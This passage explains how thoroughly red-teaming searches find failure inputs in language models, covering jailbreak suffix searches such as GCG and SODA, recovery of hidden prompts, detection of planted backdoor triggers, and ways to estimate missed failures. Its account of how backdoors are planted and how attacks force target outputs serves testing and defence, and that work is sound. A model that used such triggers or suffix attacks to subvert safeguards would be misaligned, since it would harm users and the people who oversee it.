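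The share of existing failures that a search has found can be calculated by counting every failure input equally or by weighting each by how often users will enter it. If a model has 100 failure inputs and one of them accounts for 90% of the failures users will see, a search that finds only that input has covered 1% of the inputs but 90% of the failures. The weighted share can sometimes be measured because rare-event methods can estimate the total failure rate. If that rate is 10⁻⁵ and the inputs found always fail and have a combined probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the weighted share is 20%.

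A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on how many exist, because the 3/n rule requires independent draws and the search's draws aren't independent. The model could still fail on any number of strings the search never tried.

### Where continuation finds every solution

For polynomial equations, continuation can find every solution. An equation of degree d has d roots if we allow complex numbers and count repeated roots separately. A solver can therefore start with an easy equation of the same degree, such as xᵈ − 1 = 0, and follow a path from each of its d roots to a root of the harder equation.

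Suppose the hard equation is x² − 5x + 6 = 0, with roots 2 and 3, and the easy one is x² − 1 = 0, with roots −1 and 1. The simplest homotopy is

(1 − λ)(x² − 1) + λ(x² − 5x + 6) = 0,

but it fails if the solver uses only real numbers. The two roots move towards each other, meet at x = 0.42 when λ is 0.168, and disappear. Real roots return only at λ = 0.952. The meeting point is a fold, like those in the earlier cubic example.

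Multiplying the easy equation by i, the square root of −1, removes the fold:

(1 − λ) · i · (x² − 1) + λ(x² − 5x + 6) = 0.

The easy equation still has the roots −1 and 1, but the paths now run through the complex numbers and never meet.

| λ | Path from −1 | Path from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.63 − 1.73i | 1.13 + 0.23i |
| 0.5 | 1.13 − 2.84i | 1.37 + 0.34i |
| 0.75 | 2.84 − 1.82i | 1.66 + 0.32i |
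| 1 | 3 | 2 |

In this example, any non-real multiplier would work. For larger problems, solvers choose a complex multiplier at random, and with probability 1 the paths then stay apart until λ reaches 1.

The method extends to several polynomial equations in several unknowns. The number of isolated solutions, meaning those with no other solution arbitrarily close by, is at most the product of the degrees. A quadratic and a cubic in two unknowns have at most six, so the solver follows six paths. If there are fewer solutions, some paths may run off to infinity. Rounding errors can make the solver jump from one path to another and miss a solution, but knowing the number of paths helps detect this. If two paths end at the same solution and it is not a repeated one, the solver has followed a path incorrectly and can try again with smaller steps.

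Searches over text have no such guarantee of finding every failure, however many starting points they use. Nobody knows in advance how many failure inputs a model has, so a tester cannot tell how many starting points would be enough. The failures of an easier model may not correspond one to one with those of the real model, and text has no equivalent of the complex numbers that would let a path avoid a fold. Starting from many different solutions to the easy problem will still probably find more failures than starting from one.

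### Failures that a weakened model does not share

An input that breaks a model may not work on a weakened copy of it. Wang and colleagues took 50 successful inputs for each model and tried them on its weakened copies. The inputs usually worked on the copies of Vicuna but often failed on those of Llama-2 and Llama-3. They worked most often on roughly the first 20 copies, which are closest to the original.

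Wang and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how far a copy is from the original and on the model's safety training. Overfitting in heavily tuned copies may also explain part of the result.

The test shows that the real model's failures are not simply a subset of the weaker model's. Suppose the weakest copy prints "hibiscus" with suffixes A, B and C, while the real model prints it with C, D and E. A path can keep C from the weakest copy through to the real model. It may also find D, if D is a swap or two away from a suffix it visits. If E shares no tokens with the others, the search will probably miss it, however many intermediate copies it uses.

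The test does not show how many failures a path misses in practice. The search changes its suffix at every stage, so it can end at a suffix that would not have worked on the first copy.

A hidden trigger phrase, also called a backdoor, is the extreme case. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A developer trains a small model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Someone then adds training examples that begin with a short nonsense phrase and show the model agreeing with the user. The model then accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly.

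Suppose a tester looks for this fault by following a path from a weakened copy of the model. The tester trains the copy to agree with wrong suggestions, so it agrees even without the trigger phrase, and the suffixes that work on it need not be related to the phrase. The path may still lead to a suffix that makes the original model agree. That suffix would be a real failure input, but the tester would not have found the trigger and might not suspect that one exists.

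### Recovering a hidden prompt

Researchers can measure how much a search misses by giving it a problem whose answer they already know. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) hid 10,000 random prompts of 1 to 10 tokens and tested whether several searches could reconstruct them exactly from the model's output. The model was TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

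Their own search, Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), is a relaxation that computes its blends from token scores. After each step, it shrinks all the scores slightly towards zero, rounds the blends to real tokens and checks whether those tokens give the right output. It also resets the optimiser's memory every 50 steps and restarts from random scores every 1,500 steps.

Given all the logits for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts and GCG recovered 11.8%. Given only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% and GCG recovered 1.7%. GCG made about 490,000 passes through the model per prompt, which made its maximum running time similar to SODA's.

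The version of GCG in this test accepted only improvements and never restarted, so it may have got stuck more often. Restarts are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since SODA still recovered 44.2% of prompts without its periodic resets. It recovered only 20.0% without score shrinking.

SODA's success fell steeply as prompts got longer, especially on a larger model with a larger vocabulary:

| Prompt length in tokens | TinyStories-33M | Qwen-2.5-3B |
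| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 74.1% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 66.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 0.0% |

Red-teaming suffixes usually have about 20 tokens, so a search is unlikely to find any particular one. It can still succeed often, because many inputs produce the same text. Skapars and colleagues measured this with prompts of up to three tokens. When SODA was given only the first output token, 98.2% of the prompts it found that produced that token were not the hidden prompt. This share fell to 48.8% with 10 output tokens and to zero with 50. A red-teaming target is often a short string such as "hibiscus", which a huge number of inputs can produce, so a search can find one of them and still miss the input that matters.

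Skapars and colleagues point out that when a search fails, the input may not exist, it may have a different length from the one the search assumed, or the search may have missed it. Tests with known answers reduce this ambiguity. On TinyStories-33M, SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a four-token prompt produced some output. If 1,000 steps find nothing, the chance falls to 9%. For a tester who started at 90%, it falls to 47%. These figures assume that the missing prompt resembles the random prompts in the test.

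### Recovering planted triggers

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which teams searched for triggers that the organisers had planted in models. Each model had 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. The teams knew all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 within two days of computation on an A100 GPU.

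The organisers used two scores, each from 0 to 1. Recall compared each planted trigger with the most similar string the team had submitted for that target. The other score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given the team's strings.

| Method | Recall of planted triggers | Match between output and target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
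| Random sentences | 0.14 to 0.17 | |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any target, but its strings resembled the triggers the organisers had planted no more than random sentences did. The team scored almost perfectly on the usual measure of red teaming but found essentially none of the planted failures.

Maloyan and colleagues found that the planted triggers were often not local minima of the target loss, so a search that started on the right trigger might have moved away from it to lower the loss. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase but only partly succeeded.

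One team found that starting from a known trigger for one target made the search for another target's trigger much faster, even if the two triggers and targets had nothing in common. The team kept pools of working triggers and added each new success. This warm start resembles continuation. It produced working strings sooner, but no team's recall rose clearly above chance, so a search can get faster without covering more of the failure space.

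*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the same challenge and reports a best recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random sampling. These are probably the same results rather than new evidence, because the difference of 0.027 matches the winning team's score. The paper also suggests that the gap between forcing a target and recovering its trigger grows with model size, but does not test this.

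More information about the output can make recovery possible. Skapars and colleagues used SODA on one of the challenge models and recovered six planted triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. But SODA used the logits that the model produced in response to the real trigger, which the teams did not have. An investigator might have those logits after an incident, but a tester looking for an unknown trigger before release would not.

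A search can prove that a model has a fault without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) shows that words other than the planted trigger can also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. Finding one of these substitutes is less useful for repair, because blocking only the substitute leaves the planted trigger working.

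Other triggers are much more exact. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama-2 model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a specific marker related to deployment. The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first, but none of them triggered the behaviour. An investigator could still infer the trigger's topic from that ranking. A search that used only the judge's verdict would provide no such clue, because near misses get the same verdict as ordinary prompts.

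Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to build a scanner that extracts memorised text from the model and looks for phrases that cause unusual output probabilities and attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner of this kind detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary with context, or backdoors trained not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

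These detection rates are far higher than the recall in the 2023 challenge, but detecting that a model has a backdoor is easier than finding all its triggers. The scanner also uses evidence that token searches do not use. A tester who suspects a planted trigger should therefore try to extract memorised text before running a large suffix search.

*ToxScreen* (2026) likewise finds that defenders with realistic access can recover triggers, but leaves open whether they can recover triggers that a few tokens cannot describe, such as a situation in which the year is 2028. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looks for triggers of this kind by learning changes to the model's activations that produce the bad behaviour, then comparing these changes with known internal features. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

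A tester can run a planted-answer test on a copy of their own model by training it to print "hibiscus" after each of 20 secret phrases. If the search finds 12 of the phrases, it has recovered 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. The phrases should vary in length and subject, and someone other than the person running the search should choose them. The result applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones.

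### Searching for variety or likelihood

Most token searches optimize only for a lower loss, which does not reward finding a second kind of failure. Quality-diversity search is designed to find many kinds. The tester first divides possible prompts into a grid, for example by ten topics and five writing styles, and the search keeps the best prompt it has found in each of the 50 cells. It creates new prompts by altering the stored ones. A new prompt can replace an old one only in its own cell, so prompts in a very successful style cannot replace those in other styles.

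If the search finds failures in 30 of the 50 cells, it has covered 60% of the grid. This is a useful measure of variety, but it depends on how the tester drew the grid. Splitting each topic in two could change the figure even if the search found the same failures, and the tester might not think to include a cell for an unknown trigger phrase.

Judging by Wang and colleagues' results, a tester who had only AutoDAN would have thought Llama-3 much safer than Llama-2, although GCG broke the two models at similar rates. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing a model's robustness requires a diverse set of attacks.

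A search can also aim for failures that are likely to occur in ordinary use. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, adapted adaptive stress testing, a method that looks for likely failures of systems such as self-driving cars. They train one language model to attack another:

1. The attacker reads an ordinary Reddit conversation and writes two possible continuations.
2. The tested model continues the text from each one.
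3. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scores how unsafe the results are.
4. The method adds a bonus for continuations that the tested model itself considers likely.
5. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the continuation with the higher total score.

The table compares the resulting attacker with other sources of prompts on Llama-3.1 8B. Log perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower number means more likely text.

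| Source of prompts | Unsafe responses | Log perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on a collection of risky prompts | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an attacker trained on its own successes | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Hand-written attack prompts | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter found far more failures than the other methods, and its text was only slightly less likely per token than the untrained model's. That difference compounds with length. At these averages, a 20-token continuation from ASTPrompter is about 160,000 times less likely than one from the untrained model, and one from AdvPrompter is about 500 billion times less likely. ASTPrompter's failures are much closer to ordinary use than AdvPrompter's, but the 39% is not an estimate of how often users would see one.

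The results come from one random seed and models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to act as an assistant. Llama Guard provided both the training signal and the final evaluation, so the attacker may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

Hardy and colleagues also tested each attacker on models it was not trained against. On Llama-3.1, the attacker trained against that model reached an average unsafety score of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an attacker trained against Mistral reached 0.70. Judging by the classifier's scores, Llama-3.1 had many failures that the attacker trained against it rarely found, and a tester who had run only that attacker would have had no sign of them.

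### Estimating what two searches missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many failures two searches have both missed.

Suppose one search finds 60 failures, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both sets. The second search found 30 of the first search's 60 failures, or half. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 50 failures are half of the total:

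60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the searches found 80 different failures, so an estimated 20 remain unfound. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 84 to 115, accounting only for chance variation.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. Token searches break both assumptions if they use the same target loss and start from the same exclamation marks. The next table shows a model with 40 easy failures and 360 hard ones. The numbers are averages, so some are fractions.

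| Kind of failure | Number that exist | Found by search 1 | Found by search 2 | Found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28.8 |
| Hard | 360 | 24 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 100, although 400 failures exist. The estimate is too low because both searches favour the same easy failures, which increases the overlap. The true number is far outside the interval because the interval accounts for random variation but not for this bias. If the searches favour different failures, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

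The tester also has to decide when two failures count as the same. Two searches over 20-token suffixes will almost never find an identical string, so comparing strings would give no overlap and no usable estimate. Grouping failures by kind makes more sense, for example by the topic of the request and how the prompt gets around the refusal. Broader groups increase the overlap and lower the estimate, so the tester should define the groups before seeing the results.

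Ideally, the two searches work in different ways, such as a token search and a language model that rewrites whole prompts. Planted failures can then be used to check the estimate. If the two searches have found 80% of all failures, they should also find about 16 of 20 planted phrases. If they find only four, the estimate is probably too high, unless the planted phrases are unusually hard to find.
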